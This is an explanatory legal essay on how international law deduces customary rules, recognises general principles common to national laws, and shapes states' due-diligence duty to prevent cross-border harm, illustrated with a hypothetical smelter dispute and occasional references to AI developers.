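In the 2012 case between Nicaragua and Colombia, the International Court of Justice treated two rules about islands as a package. Under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, an island normally has the same maritime zones as any other land, but a rock that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own has no exclusive economic zone or continental shelf. The Court had already treated the general rule as customary law, so it held that the limit for rocks was customary law too. Without the limit, a state could use a bare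 rock to claim a huge area of sea, which governments had not accepted when they gave islands such large zones.

Talmon thinks deduction can make up the shortfall when the evidence for a specific rule is inconclusive. The Commission gives deduction a smaller role and would still require the rule to pass the two-element test. United Nations records of the drafting show that one member objected even to this limited concession, complaining that the discussion of deduction "watered down" the requirement to prove both elements.

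### How deductions fail

Some deductions fail because the broad premise is too vague. Lando notes that one can trace virtually every rule of international law back to sovereign equality. In 2014 the Court derived from it a state's right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers, after Australian agents had seized papers from a lawyer who worked for Timor-Leste. This was an interim order, so the right only had to be plausible, but it is still far more specific than the principle that states are equal. Northland could use the same principle to conclude that no foreign government may demand data from its factories. When both sides can deduce what they want from a principle, a court has to look at state practice.

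Lando argues that to find out whether sovereign equality includes a ban on intervention, a lawyer would have to study what states do and say about it. If she finds enough evidence, she has proved the ban by induction and no longer needs the deduction, but without that evidence she has no grounds for the deduction's premise.

This argument rules out too much if we apply it to every rule. The ban on the use of force covers an attack by drone without separate state practice on drones, because the ban applies whether or not the pilot is in the aircraft. A lawyer who reaches that conclusion is applying an old rule to new facts. The dilemma is a real problem when the broad rule is so vague that the lawyer has to add most of the content herself.

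Some analogies fail because the new case differs from the old one in a way that matters. Lando illustrates analogy with someone who has seen a pot of water boil on a fire and may conclude that a pot of oil will boil too. Both are liquids, but in an ordinary kitchen the oil will probably smoke and catch fire first.

The Libya and Malta judgment has a similar weakness. The Court described the continental shelf and the exclusive economic zone as "different and distinct". Lando points out that the law defines a state's rights over the seabed of the zone by reference to the rules on the shelf. If anything, then, the test for the shelf should carry over to the zone, but the Court applied the zone's test to the shelf. It could also have given more weight to the fact that states had long based their claims to the shelf on the way the land continues under the sea, which is an important difference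 between the two. Judges can't settle by logic which similarities count. A lawyer can narrow the choice by asking what the original rule is for, but judges will still have a good deal of discretion.

Finally, states may have rejected the specific rule. In 1996 the Court gave an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Opponents of the weapons made a strong deductive argument that the law of war forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians and soldiers, and therefore forbids nuclear weapons, which cannot do so. The Court agreed that using them seemed scarcely reconcilable with the law of war. But a number of states had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades, and many had voted against or abstained on the General Assembly resolutions that called the weapons illegal. The Court held, by its president's casting vote, that using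 them would generally be unlawful, but said it could not decide about an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake.

Nuclear powers can, to some extent, block an inconvenient conclusion, because customary law consists of what states accept. They denied that any ban on the weapons existed, whereas the United States in *Nicaragua* accepted the ban on force and pleaded self-defence.

### What a sound deduction needs

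Courts can deduce a specific rule from a broad one only if the broad rule is itself customary law, supported by practice and *opinio juris*, and is definite enough to rule something out. Southland could rely on the prevention duty if its lawyers can prove that duty is customary law, but "states should be good neighbours" is too vague to support its claim.

The new case must then fall within the rule. If the lawyers rely on an analogy instead, the two cases must share whatever explains why the rule exists. Smoke and polluted river water probably do, because both carry harm across a border to victims who cannot stop it at its source.

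The conclusion must also follow from the premises, and a duty to send Southland monthly figures does not. Northland has to take reasonable steps, but it could do that by inspecting the factory every week without sharing the readings. A duty to warn Southland about an accidental release of poison is much easier to defend, because people who don't know about the poison can't avoid it, and Northland's inspections won't help them once it is in the air.

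The lawyers then have to check the deduction against what governments have said and done. If governments have discussed the specific rule and refused it, or have openly acted as though it didn't exist, the deduction fails even if its logic is perfect. If they have done nothing because the problem is new, the deduced rule can stand for now, though it is weaker than one supported by practice specific to it. The more detail the lawyers add, such as deadlines, thresholds or a format for the readings, the more of that practice they will need.

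## Can a duty common to national laws become an international one?

Almost every country lets a farmer claim compensation from a factory that carelessly kills her trees. If national laws have this duty in common, Southland's lawyers could also argue that states owe it to one another as a general principle of law.

To establish a general principle, lawyers can study civil codes and court judgments rather than how governments treat one another, as they would for custom. There are plenty of these codes and judgments, even on questions that have never arisen between governments. For example, national courts generally refuse to retry a dispute that a court has finally decided, and the International Court of Justice applies the same rule to its own judgments as a general principle. But the Court has rarely relied on general principles, and mostly for points of procedure like this one. A principle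 that made states liable for carelessness would go much further.

### The twelve conclusions

The International Law Commission took up general principles of law in 2018. In May 2025 its Drafting Committee agreed on twelve draft conclusions, set out in the Commission's *General principles of law* (2025). That year's session was too short to prepare commentaries, so the Commission postponed its final decision. The full Commission adopted all twelve conclusions on 27 April 2026 and finished adopting the commentaries on 27 July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The conclusions do not bind states.

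The Commission's agreement is weaker than it looks. Writing as assistants to the Russian member, Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin (2026) recall in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* that nearly everything on 27 April passed without substantial comment because the members were waiting to argue about the immunity of officials. They also note the Commission's view that its final commentaries should not record disagreements, so the members may have disagreed on a point even if the commentary mentions no dissent.

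The basic requirement, in Conclusion 2, is that the "community of nations" must recognise a principle. The phrase replaces "civilized nations" in the Court's Statute, which everyone involved considered outdated. Under Conclusion 3, general principles can come from national law and "may be formed" within international law itself, a more tentative wording. Most of the other conclusions explain how to find each type and what it can do. Lawyers may use court decisions and scholarly writing as aids, and general principles rank neither above nor below treaties and custom. A principle can also exist alongside a customary rule with the same content.

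### From national law to international law

A lawyer who relies on national law must first compare national legal systems to find a principle common to them, then show that the principle is compatible with the international system. The Commission calls this second step transposition.

The comparison of national laws must be "wide and representative", cover different regions of the world, and include court decisions as well as legislation. A comparison can easily fall short of this, as governments' written comments in another International Law Commission document, *General principles of law* (2025), show. Brazil complained that UN documents often leave out material from Portuguese-speaking countries and asked for an explicit reference to the world's languages. Israel wanted lawyers to consider hybrid systems, which mix several legal traditions, and to give more weight to the highest courts.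 The Drafting Committee did not change the text.

National laws don't have to match word for word. *Fourth report on general principles of law* (Vázquez-Bermúdez, 2025), written by the special rapporteur for the Commission's project, quotes a 2009 judgment in which the Caribbean Court of Justice said that a principle could be "widely accepted" without every member state expressing it identically. The judgment concerned regional principles, a possibility that conclusion 12 leaves open, but the point about wording makes just as much sense worldwide.

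A familiar rule of national law may still fail to become international law. In 1966 the International Court of Justice considered whether Ethiopia and Liberia could sue South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. Some national systems let any member of the community sue to protect a public interest. The Court said that no such right existed in international law at the time, and refused to import it as a general principle.

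Governments disagree about who decides that a principle is compatible. In its 2023 commentary, the Commission said that recognition was "implicit" once a principle passed the compatibility test. The United Kingdom was not persuaded, and the United States wanted some objective sign that states had accepted the principle internationally, such as a government invoking it before a court. The Drafting Committee did not adopt the American wording. Its chair explained in *General principles of law* (Oyarzábal, 2025) that transposition needs no formal act by states, and that states need not have recognised a national principle specifically as a source of international law.

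This matters a great deal for negligence, because a parliament that enacts a rule about careless drivers is not thinking about what its country owes neighbouring states. Under the Commission's approach, the statute could still help create an international obligation. The American approach protects governments from such unexpected obligations, but it requires something close to state practice, and lawyers turn to general principles to avoid having to prove that.

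The United States also suggested that a state might escape a general principle by objecting persistently, as it can with custom. Vázquez-Bermúdez replied that lawyers have hardly ever applied that exemption to general principles, and that a government would have to follow legal developments worldwide to know when to object. He is probably right about the practicalities, but this makes it more important to be strict when comparing national laws and transposing a principle from them to international law.

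### Can international law produce its own principles?

No state objected to deriving general principles from national law. The argument was about principles formed within the international system. Under conclusion 7, the community of nations must have recognised such a principle as "intrinsic" to that system. According to the 2023 commentary, this means the principle is specific to international law and reflects and regulates its basic features.

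Brazil, the Czech Republic, Israel, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States doubted in writing that such principles are a separate source of law, or that the Commission had shown they are. France, Ireland, Romania and Slovakia questioned them in debate. The main worry is that lawyers could use them to get around the test for custom. If Southland couldn't prove enough state practice or *opinio juris* for its rule on smoke readings, it could call the rule a general principle instead. Michael Wood, then a British member of the Commission, had warned of "custom lite", and the United States repeated his warning.

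Other members shared some of Wood's scepticism. Bjorge (2023) reports in *General Principles of Law Formed Within the International Legal System* that the French member, Mathias Forteau, saw no real practice behind the idea. Sean Murphy, the American member, accepted that such principles could exist but wanted a narrow definition, because he feared that miscellaneous principles would overwhelm the other sources of law.

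Supporters answer that every legal system can produce its own principles. Chile and Ecuador made this argument, and the Nordic countries also backed the category but wanted a high threshold. Singapore took a middle position, offering as possible examples the sovereign equality of states and the rule that a court needs a state's consent to judge it.

Both sides appeal to the committee of jurists that drafted the Court's Statute in 1920. Brazil and Israel say that its records support only principles from national law. Lord Phillimore, the British member, described general principles as those that all nations accept in their domestic law. But the French member, Albert de Lapradelle, preferred not to specify their source, and Bjorge points out that the final text followed his suggestion. Bjorge adds that Dionisio Anzilotti, who had been the committee's secretary-general and later became a judge,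 thought "general principles" covered international principles and even gave them priority. This history is good evidence that the drafters did not exclude international principles, but it doesn't show how to identify one.

The number of supporters is also disputed. Brazil wrote that the vast majority of states had expressed doubts in the General Assembly's legal committee. Vázquez-Bermúdez, who favours the category, lists sixteen delegations that supported it, one of them speaking for five Nordic countries. Only about ten states appear as sceptical in his account or the written comments, so Brazil's claim looks exaggerated.

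The sceptics have a better point about the examples. As the Czech Republic observed, principles such as sovereign equality already belong to customary law, so it is hard to see what also calling them general principles of law adds. The Drafting Committee promised fewer and more solid examples in response, and it deleted a paragraph that had left room for principles not intrinsic to the international legal system. But Oyarzábal confirmed that these principles do not have to pass the two-element test for custom, which is what worried the United States.

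A lawyer who bases a duty of care on negligence law can avoid this dispute, because her principle comes from national legal systems. The dispute matters more for the precautionary principle, if its supporters say that the principle arose within international law itself.

### Comparing six laws on carelessness

Suppose Northland's smoke kills the farmer's trees, and a local haulier loses a season's work because there are no apples to carry. The smoke hasn't injured the haulier or damaged his lorry, so lawyers call his loss purely economic. The table shows the basic rule in six legal systems and how each would treat his claim.

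| Legal system | Basic rule | The haulier's lost income |
|---|---|---|
| England (common law) | The claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and damage that the breach caused | Normally not recoverable |
| France, Civil Code, Articles 1240 and 1241 | Anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, and fault includes carelessness | Recoverable if the loss is certain and a direct result of the fault |
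| Germany, Civil Code, section 823(1) | Anyone who intentionally or carelessly, and unlawfully, injures another's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay compensation | Normally not recoverable under this rule |
| China, Civil Code, Article 1165 | Anyone whose fault infringes another's civil rights and interests and causes damage is liable | Not settled by the code's wording |
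| Brazil, Civil Code, Articles 186 and 927 | Anyone who carelessly violates another's right and causes damage must repair it | No express bar, but the loss must follow directly |
| Jordan, Civil Code, Articles 256 and 257 | Anyone who harms another must pay compensation, with extra conditions if the harm was indirect | No express bar, but the loss must be a natural result of the act |

All six legal systems require damage and causation. They also require fault, with an important exception in Jordan, whose code draws on Islamic law. Islamic law traditionally distinguishes a person who does harm directly, who must pay even if he was careful, from one who only sets its cause in motion. Brazil also imposes liability without fault for inherently risky activities, and the other systems have special rules of this kind, often for defective products.

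These stricter rules are compatible with a common principle that people must pay for harm they cause carelessly, as long as the lawyer doesn't claim that they must pay only for such harm. In Jordan, a person who does direct harm is liable even if he was careful, but a careless person who does direct harm is liable too, so the principle can still hold there. The systems also tend to measure carelessness in a similar way, by comparing the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, so a factory manager usually can't excuse himself by saying that he did his honest best.

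The world's legal systems do not share the duty of care as a distinct requirement. English courts ask whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty before they ask whether he was careless. French courts skip this first step and deal with most of the same concerns under fault, damage and causation. German law limits claims mainly through its list of protected interests, although German judges have also developed safety duties for people who create or control a source of danger. Despite these differences, the results often coincide, especially when someone's own act injures a person or damages property.

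National laws differ most over purely economic loss. In 1972 England's Court of Appeal heard a claim against contractors who had cut a power cable and stopped a factory's steel furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for four more batches it could have melted during the power cut. French law has no general rule against claims for that kind of loss. If an AI agent took a hosting service offline, many of the service's customers would suffer it, so a principle common to national laws would leave out some of the most likely claims.

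The comparison therefore supports the modest principle that someone whose own careless act injures another person or damages their property should pay compensation. Six countries are not a representative sample, and a proper survey would need far more African and Asian law, as well as court decisions to check what the codes mean in practice. Fewer countries would share the principle if it included details such as what counts as careless.

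### What survives the move

Arnold McNair, a British judge on the International Court of Justice, warned in 1950 against importing private-law institutions into international law "lock, stock and barrel". European Union law shows how much national rules can change when judges adapt them. The EU's treaties require the Union to pay for damage its institutions cause, following the general principles common to its members' laws. The EU's judges kept the requirements of damage and causation. But for institutions with wide discretion, they also require a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives individuals rights, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. These judges had a treaty that required them to draw on national laws, and fewer than thirty countries to compare.

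**A duty between states** is possible in theory. If Northland's navy carelessly rammed a Southland ferry, the common principle would fit the facts quite well. But the international law of state responsibility starts from the breach of an obligation and has no general requirement of fault, so a free-standing rule about carelessness would fit awkwardly with it. Under Conclusion 10, lawyers also turn to general principles mainly when other rules don't resolve an issue, and between states the prevention duty already covers much of what such a rule would.

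The principle is much weaker against a home state that failed to supervise a private company, because the careless act was the company's. The relevant comparison would then be how national laws treat regulators who fail to stop someone else from doing harm, and those laws are far less favourable to claimants. In a 1987 appeal from Hong Kong, depositors who had lost money sued the official responsible for supervising deposit-taking companies, and the judges in London held that he owed them no duty of care. French courts have required gross fault before holding the state liable for poor banking supervision, and under German legislation the financial regulator acts only in the public interest. A government accused of neglecting its AI developers could cite all of this. Courts may be more willing to protect lives than money, but the lawyer would have to prove that separately.

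**A duty on companies** is even harder to establish this way. National laws already bind companies, but agreement among those laws does not by itself create an international obligation for them. Under Conclusion 10, general principles can be a basis for "substantive rights and obligations", but it does not state that private companies bear them. Arbitrators have applied general principles to oil companies, but the company and the government had often agreed to this in their contract. A stranger harmed by an AI agent has no such agreement, so she is still better off suing under national negligence law.

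**A standard for interpreting other rules** is the most realistic result. Conclusion 10 lets lawyers use general principles to "interpret and complement" other international rules. The Drafting Committee listed this function after substantive obligations to avoid implying that general principles serve only to interpret, but for negligence it may be the most useful function. *General Principles of Law and the Interpretation of CIL* suggests that balanced use of general principles could make the interpretation of customary rules more coherent.

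Suppose a tribunal has to decide whether Northland took reasonable steps when it left a smelter uninspected for two years. National judges have often decided similar questions, and they tend to expect more care when the possible harm is severe, when the defendant should have foreseen it, and when a precaution would have been cheap. The tribunal could borrow that reasoning without claiming that Northland owes the farmer a duty under English or French law. It could reason the same way about a home state that learned of a dangerous failure at an AI developer and did nothing. But national law would only help the tribunal decide how much care was reasonable. Southland would still need a treaty or customary rule that obliged Northland to take care.

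## How did the duty to prevent cross-border harm arise, and what does it demand?

Southland needs the prevention duty, a customary rule that the International Court of Justice has treated as settled law since the 1990s. Few governments now deny that the rule exists, but no court ever made a government prove it as Denmark and the Netherlands had to prove equidistance. Arbitrators borrowed the idea from national cases, judges announced it, and governments endorsed it at conferences before most of the evidence for it appeared.

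### A warship and an island

*La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024) traces due diligence in international law to nineteenth-century state practice and arbitrations on wartime neutrality and the treatment of foreigners.

The best-known of these disputes concerned the *Alabama*, a warship that a private shipyard near Liverpool built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government while the ship was under construction, but officials acted too late to stop it leaving, and it captured or destroyed dozens of merchant ships. In the Treaty of Washington (1871), the two countries agreed that a neutral government must use due diligence to prevent anyone from fitting out such a ship in its ports. Britain stated in the treaty that it did not accept that this had been the law at the time of the events. The arbitrators still applied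 the agreed rule, and in 1872 they ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars for the losses that the *Alabama* and other ships had caused. They also held that a neutral government's diligence had to be in proportion to the risk its failure would create for the warring sides.

The rule came from a treaty, so the award doesn't prove that it is also customary international law. But later cases followed the award's pattern, in which a private company does something dangerous and the government is responsible for its own failure to stop it.

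Max Huber supplied a broader basis in 1928, when he arbitrated a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas. He reasoned that because a state has the exclusive right to govern its territory, it has an obligation to protect the rights of other states there. The argument is appealing because if only Northland may send inspectors into Northland's factories, Southland has to rely on Northland to send them. But Huber was explaining why a state has to govern an island to own it, so he had no reason to work out how much protection the obligation requires.

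### The smelter at Trail

The story of the farmer's apple trees has a real precedent. From the 1890s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. In 1935 Canada agreed with the United States to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to send the rest of the dispute to arbitration.

In their final award of 1941, the arbitrators said that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The consequences had to be serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The arbitrators had found no earlier international decision on air or water pollution, so they turned to US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. In one of these, Georgia complained that copper smelters in Tennessee were killing its forests.

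In Talmon's terms, this was deduction by analogy. The analogy has a weakness, because Georgia and Tennessee belong to one country and cannot leave its Supreme Court's jurisdiction, whereas Canada and the United States are independent. The 1935 agreement also required the arbitrators to apply American law alongside international law. It was based on the assumption that Canada would pay for any damage they found, so they never had to decide whether a state that had not agreed to pay would be liable.

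*Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) lists *Trail Smelter* among the cases that applied due diligence. The case fits that description only loosely, because the arbitrators asked how much damage the smoke had done and hardly considered how careful Canada had been. They limited the smelter's sulphur emissions and required compensation for future damage even if the smelter stayed within those limits, which is closer to a guarantee than to the duty that states recognise today.

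### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters off Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about them, because it watched the strait closely and its lookouts would have seen the minelaying.

The treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the Court relied on "general and well-recognized principles". One of these was that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The Court asserted this principle without citing any state practice. It then deduced from its principles that Albania should have warned the approaching ships.

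The wording of the rule in *Corfu Channel* mattered more than the Court's reasoning because it covers any act that violates another state's rights, whereas *Trail Smelter* had dealt with fumes. Ridings says the Court appears to have thought that due diligence had by then become a separate duty, a view that lawyers still dispute.

### Principle 21 and the missing claims

Governments took up the idea in 1972, at a United Nations conference on the environment in Stockholm. Principle 21 of their declaration confirmed each state's right to exploit its own resources, along with its "responsibility to ensure" that activities within its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas that no state governs, such as the high seas. The declaration wasn't binding, and it didn't derive the principle from state practice. But Canada said that Principle 21 reflected existing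 law, and its view carries some weight because it had paid for the damage caused by smoke from the Trail smelter.

Governments' conduct provides weaker support for the duty. France kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific until 1974. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 and fallout reached much of Europe, no government brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union. Those governments knew what had happened, had suffered losses and had plenty of time to react, so a sceptic could treat their silence as evidence against the duty. Perhaps they saw no court that would hear the case, or valued relations with Moscow more than compensation. Some may also have worried about facing similar claims over their own reactors.

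The International Court of Justice discussed none of this in its 1996 *Nuclear Weapons* opinion. It said in one sentence that states' general obligation to ensure respect for the environment beyond their borders was "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". This was another assertion, and its wording was close to Principle 21. The judges examined state practice much more thoroughly when considering whether the weapons themselves were legal.

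### From a river to the climate

The Court developed the modern duty in disputes about rivers. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two large mills on the river between them. The Court called prevention a customary rule, citing *Corfu Channel* and the *Nuclear Weapons* opinion. Neither had surveyed state practice, so citing them doesn't establish the rule from what states do.

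On one point the Court's reasoning at least sounded inductive. It said that states had accepted environmental impact assessment so widely that general international law might now require one when a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. The Court listed no examples, but a proper survey would probably have supported it, since many countries already had statutes requiring assessments and both sides agreed that Uruguay had needed one.

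Five years later the Court decided two linked cases about the San Juan river. Nicaragua had dredged the river, and Costa Rica had built a road along its bank. The Court extended the assessment requirement from industrial projects to any activity that risks significant harm across a border, because the underlying principle was the same. This deduction from the rule's purpose was quite safe, since mud from a badly built road can damage a river much as factory waste can. The Court also inferred duties to notify and consult the other state. Judge Joan Donoghue, in a separate opinion, was uneasy about stating such specific requirements without examining state practice and *opinio juris*.

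The Court applied the duty to greenhouse gases in its climate opinion of July 2025. It said the duty is not limited to direct harm from one state to another, in response to some governments' argument that a rule from disputes between neighbours, each with an identifiable source of pollution, could not automatically be extended to gases that come from every country and mix in the atmosphere. The Court again deduced the result from an established rule, but this time it had heard from far more governments, with ninety-six states taking part in the hearings. Ridings reports that many of the written statements aligned fairly closely with the opinion.

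Those statements are better evidence for the duty than anything the Court had cited before, because governments made them formally, as statements of law. But Ridings found that governments used "prevention principle", "no-harm principle" and "duty of due diligence" inconsistently, so they may have agreed on less than it appears. A lawyer can now defend a customary duty to prevent serious pollution with some confidence, but she needs a further argument for other kinds of harm because the governments were discussing the environment.

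### What Northland has to do

Suppose a company wants to build a second smelter in Northland, three miles from the border. The prevention duty applies because the smelter will be under Northland's jurisdiction, even though a private company will own it. The duty would also apply to a ship registered in Northland, or to a factory in territory that Northland's army controlled.

The law is less clear if the company builds its smelter in a third country. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, notes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad. He wants the International Law Commission, of which he is a member, to settle whether due diligence is mainly about territory and neighbours or about how a state should behave in general.

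The duty also applies only where there is a risk of significant harm. In the commentary to its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, the Commission defines "significant" as more than detectable, but not necessarily serious or substantial. This threshold is lower than the one in *Trail Smelter*. A faint smell of sulphur in Southland would not count as significant harm, but a few acres of dead trees probably would.

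Northland is responsible only for what it knew or should have known about. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court refused to assume that a state knows about everything on its territory. But because a foreign government can't investigate there, the Court allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Oyarzábal argues that due diligence has long required states to be as vigilant in identifying risks as a good government would be, and that a state should know more as technology improves. Northland could not avoid the duty by refusing to buy instruments that every other industrial country uses.

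Before work begins, Northland has to find out whether the smelter poses such a risk. If a preliminary check suggests that it does, Northland must make sure there is a full impact assessment. Nicaragua didn't need one for its dredging, because the project posed no risk of significant harm. Customary law doesn't specify what the assessment must contain, and the Court in *Pulp Mills* left most of that to each state's own legislation, but the assessment must come before construction. Costa Rica produced studies of its road after construction had started, and the Court held that these came too late.

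If the assessment confirms the risk, Northland must notify Southland and consult it in good faith where that is necessary to decide on precautions. The Commission's 2001 articles would also require Northland to send the available technical information and wait up to six months for an answer before authorising the project. Southland has no veto, so if the talks fail, Northland may go ahead, but it must take Southland's interests into account. The six-month period is the Commission's proposal, and it would be hard to show that custom requires it.

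The articles would also give Southland some of the smoke readings it wanted. Under Article 12, the states concerned exchange available information relevant to prevention while the activity continues. But Article 14 lets a government withhold data vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. A home state that did not want to share information about an AI developer would probably cite both grounds.

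Northland has to supervise the smelter once it is running. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court required states to enforce their rules with some vigilance and to monitor private operators, and it expected monitoring to continue throughout a project's life. If the manager switches the filters off at night and Northland's inspectors visit only by appointment, Northland may be in breach even though its law is good.

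A claimant usually finds it easier to prove that a state skipped one of these steps than to prove the harm. Argentina showed that Uruguay had failed to notify it properly through the two countries' river commission, but not that the mills had polluted the river. The surviving mill stayed open and Argentina received no compensation. Nicaragua proved that Costa Rica had skipped an assessment, but not that the road had significantly harmed the river.

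In those cases, the Court seemed to treat harm as necessary for a breach of the prevention duty itself. Donoghue disagreed, arguing that a state can breach it through carelessness at the planning stage even if no damage follows. The climate opinion is closer to her position. Ridings quotes the Court as saying that a state that fails to use due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm "commits an internationally wrongful act".

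### When disaster is unlikely

Many dangerous activities have only a tiny chance of going wrong in a given year. Article 2 of the Commission's 2001 articles covers these by defining risk to include both "a high probability of causing significant transboundary harm" and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

According to the commentary, what matters is the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Consider three plants near Northland's border:

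| Plant | Chance of harm each year | Harm in Southland | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter without filters | 9 in 10 | An orchard worth 1 million dollars | Yes, as likely and significant |
| Chemical works | 1 in 10,000 | Thousands of deaths | Yes, as unlikely but disastrous |
| Small paint factory | 1 in 10,000 | An orchard worth 1 million dollars | Almost certainly not |

The figures are only illustrations, because the Commission gave no formula, set no minimum probability, and did not say how bad a disaster has to be. The word "includes" allows for cases in between, such as a moderate chance of very serious harm.

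The duty covers only risks that a properly informed observer would have recognised, so a government need not guard against every imaginable risk. This limit is a problem for new technologies, whose worst effects may be the hardest to assess. The precautionary principle is one proposed answer.

The General Assembly has commended the articles to governments but has not turned them into a treaty, and the Commission was partly developing the law when it wrote them. But in its climate opinion, the Court also judged risk by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. That supports the general idea behind Article 2, though not all of its wording.

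The articles also cover less than the definition of risk suggests. They apply only to harm to people, property or the environment that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission used this phrase to exclude, for example, the effects of one country's monetary policy on another. A chemical leak clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a computer program that destroys files abroad does.

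### How much diligence is enough?

Because the prevention duty is an obligation of conduct, a court would judge Northland by its effort. The effort required depends on the danger, on what people know about it, and to some extent on what the state can afford.

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company to explore for minerals on the international seabed, but worried about having to pay for the company's mistakes. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a sponsoring state must "deploy adequate means" and "do the utmost" to make the company follow the rules, but does not have to guarantee that it will. A state that has taken all the necessary measures is not liable for damage the company causes.

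The Chamber said the state needed laws and a way to enforce them, not just a contract with the company. The standard was stricter for riskier activities, and precautions that were once sufficient could become inadequate as scientific knowledge improved. The Chamber was interpreting the Convention on the Law of the Sea, but later courts have described due diligence in much the same way outside that treaty.

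It is harder to say how far the duty depends on a state's capacity. The Chamber held that rich and poor sponsoring states have the same general responsibilities, since companies would otherwise set up in whichever country demanded least. The Commission's 2001 commentary treats a state's economic level as relevant, but not as an excuse for doing nothing. Oyarzábal, crediting his colleagues Nguyen, Sall and Fathalla, also argues that the assessment should reflect each state's ability. He adds that poorer states may need help from others to meet the standard, and that due diligence must not become completely relative. This flexibility doesn't help a rich state with skilled regulators, because a state that can do more is held to a higher standard.

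The legal scholar Joanna Kulesza calls due diligence a "deliberately flexible standard", and governments have sometimes treated that flexibility as permission to do what they like. Ridings recalls that lawyers came to see due diligence as soft law and that it was "not perceived as being particularly meaningful".

International courts have recently set a strict standard of care for states on climate change. In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must use "stringent" due diligence to prevent greenhouse gases from polluting the sea, because of the high risk of serious and irreversible harm. It said the standard could be even stricter for pollution that crosses borders. The International Court of Justice also called the standard stringent in 2025, and according to Ridings, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights described it as "heightened" or "enhanced".

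The International Court of Justice said that a state's diligence should be "determined objectively", so a government can't defend itself just by showing that it sincerely thought its measures were adequate. Ridings lists factors in this assessment, including available scientific and technological information, relevant international rules and standards, and the state's capabilities. The Court also held that a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit private companies' emissions.

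But Ridings notes that neither court explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. Presumably it gives states less room to argue that precautions are too expensive, and requires them to act earlier and inspect more closely. Lawyers should also be careful about applying "stringent" to other dangers, because the judges used it for a threat on which they had decades of scientific assessments, many of which governments had approved line by line. Few other hazards have a record like that.

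### Is due diligence a duty of its own?

Suppose a printer in Northland forges Southland's banknotes. The environmental cases don't help Southland, because forgery isn't pollution. If due diligence is a free-standing duty, Northland must take reasonable steps to stop the printer once it knows about the forgery, as long as the forgery violates Southland's rights. If due diligence is only a standard attached to other duties, Southland must prove that a rule against counterfeiting exists before it can ask whether Northland was careful enough.

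The US Supreme Court took the broader view in 1887, in the case of Ramon Arjona, who was accused of forging a Colombian bank's notes. It said that every government must use due diligence to prevent people in its territory from wronging other nations, and concluded that governments must therefore punish counterfeiters. Huber's reasoning and *Corfu Channel* support this view. Ridings adds that many states have repeated the *Corfu Channel* formula in their statements on cyber operations.

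McDonald (2019), then an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, disagrees, arguing that international law contains no general principle of due diligence. He accepts that a particular rule may require due diligence, but says lawyers must examine that rule to find out. Government lawyers often have reason to prefer narrow obligations. But his position follows naturally from the two-element test, because evidence that states accept a duty to control smelters doesn't show that they accept one to control printers.

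The *Corfu Channel* formula also depends on rights established elsewhere, because it applies only to acts "contrary to the rights of other States". Ridings asks which rights those are. If Southland has no legal right to be free from a certain kind of harm, a general duty to respect its rights won't create one. If supporters of a free-standing duty are right, Southland would still have less to prove, since it would have to establish its right but not a separate obligation on Northland to protect that right.

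Oyarzábal suggests separating three ideas. The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation, forbidding states from allowing harmful activities within their jurisdiction or control. The prevention principle would apply that rule to the environment, with its threshold of significant harm and its impact assessments. Due diligence would be the standard for judging a state's compliance. This makes the terms much clearer, but a lawyer with a case outside environmental law would still have to prove that the no-harm rule covers it.

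States disagree about the legal character of due diligence. Oyarzábal reports that most states in the climate proceedings connected it with primary obligations, which set out what states must do, rather than secondary rules, which govern the consequences of a breach. Several wanted to extend the concept beyond environmental harm, drop the threshold of significance and have it absorb the prevention principle. In a lecture for Cambridge's Lauterpacht Centre, Ridings asked whether the Court had allowed for a general duty or had limited due diligence to a standard. The Court did call it "a standard of conduct", which supports McDonald's view. But the Court was asked about climate change, and Ridings says the climate opinions did not address the legal character of due diligence.

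The law of state responsibility doesn't generally require fault, but a due diligence test depends on whether the state was careless. Ridings wonders whether this brings fault in "through the back door". Oyarzábal thinks the difficulty disappears once a primary rule specifies the conduct it requires, because a state that fails to carry out a required inspection has broken the rule. That works well for inspections and impact assessments, but it is less convincing where the rule requires only reasonable measures, since a judge must then decide how careful the state should have been.

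### The Commission's project

The International Law Commission has started to work on these questions. Its *Due diligence in international law* records that the Commission took up the topic in May 2025 and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports. Her first report, from 2026, surveys material on due diligence since the late nineteenth century and identifies the questions for later reports. She introduced it on 29 June, and the Commission finished debating it on 7 July.

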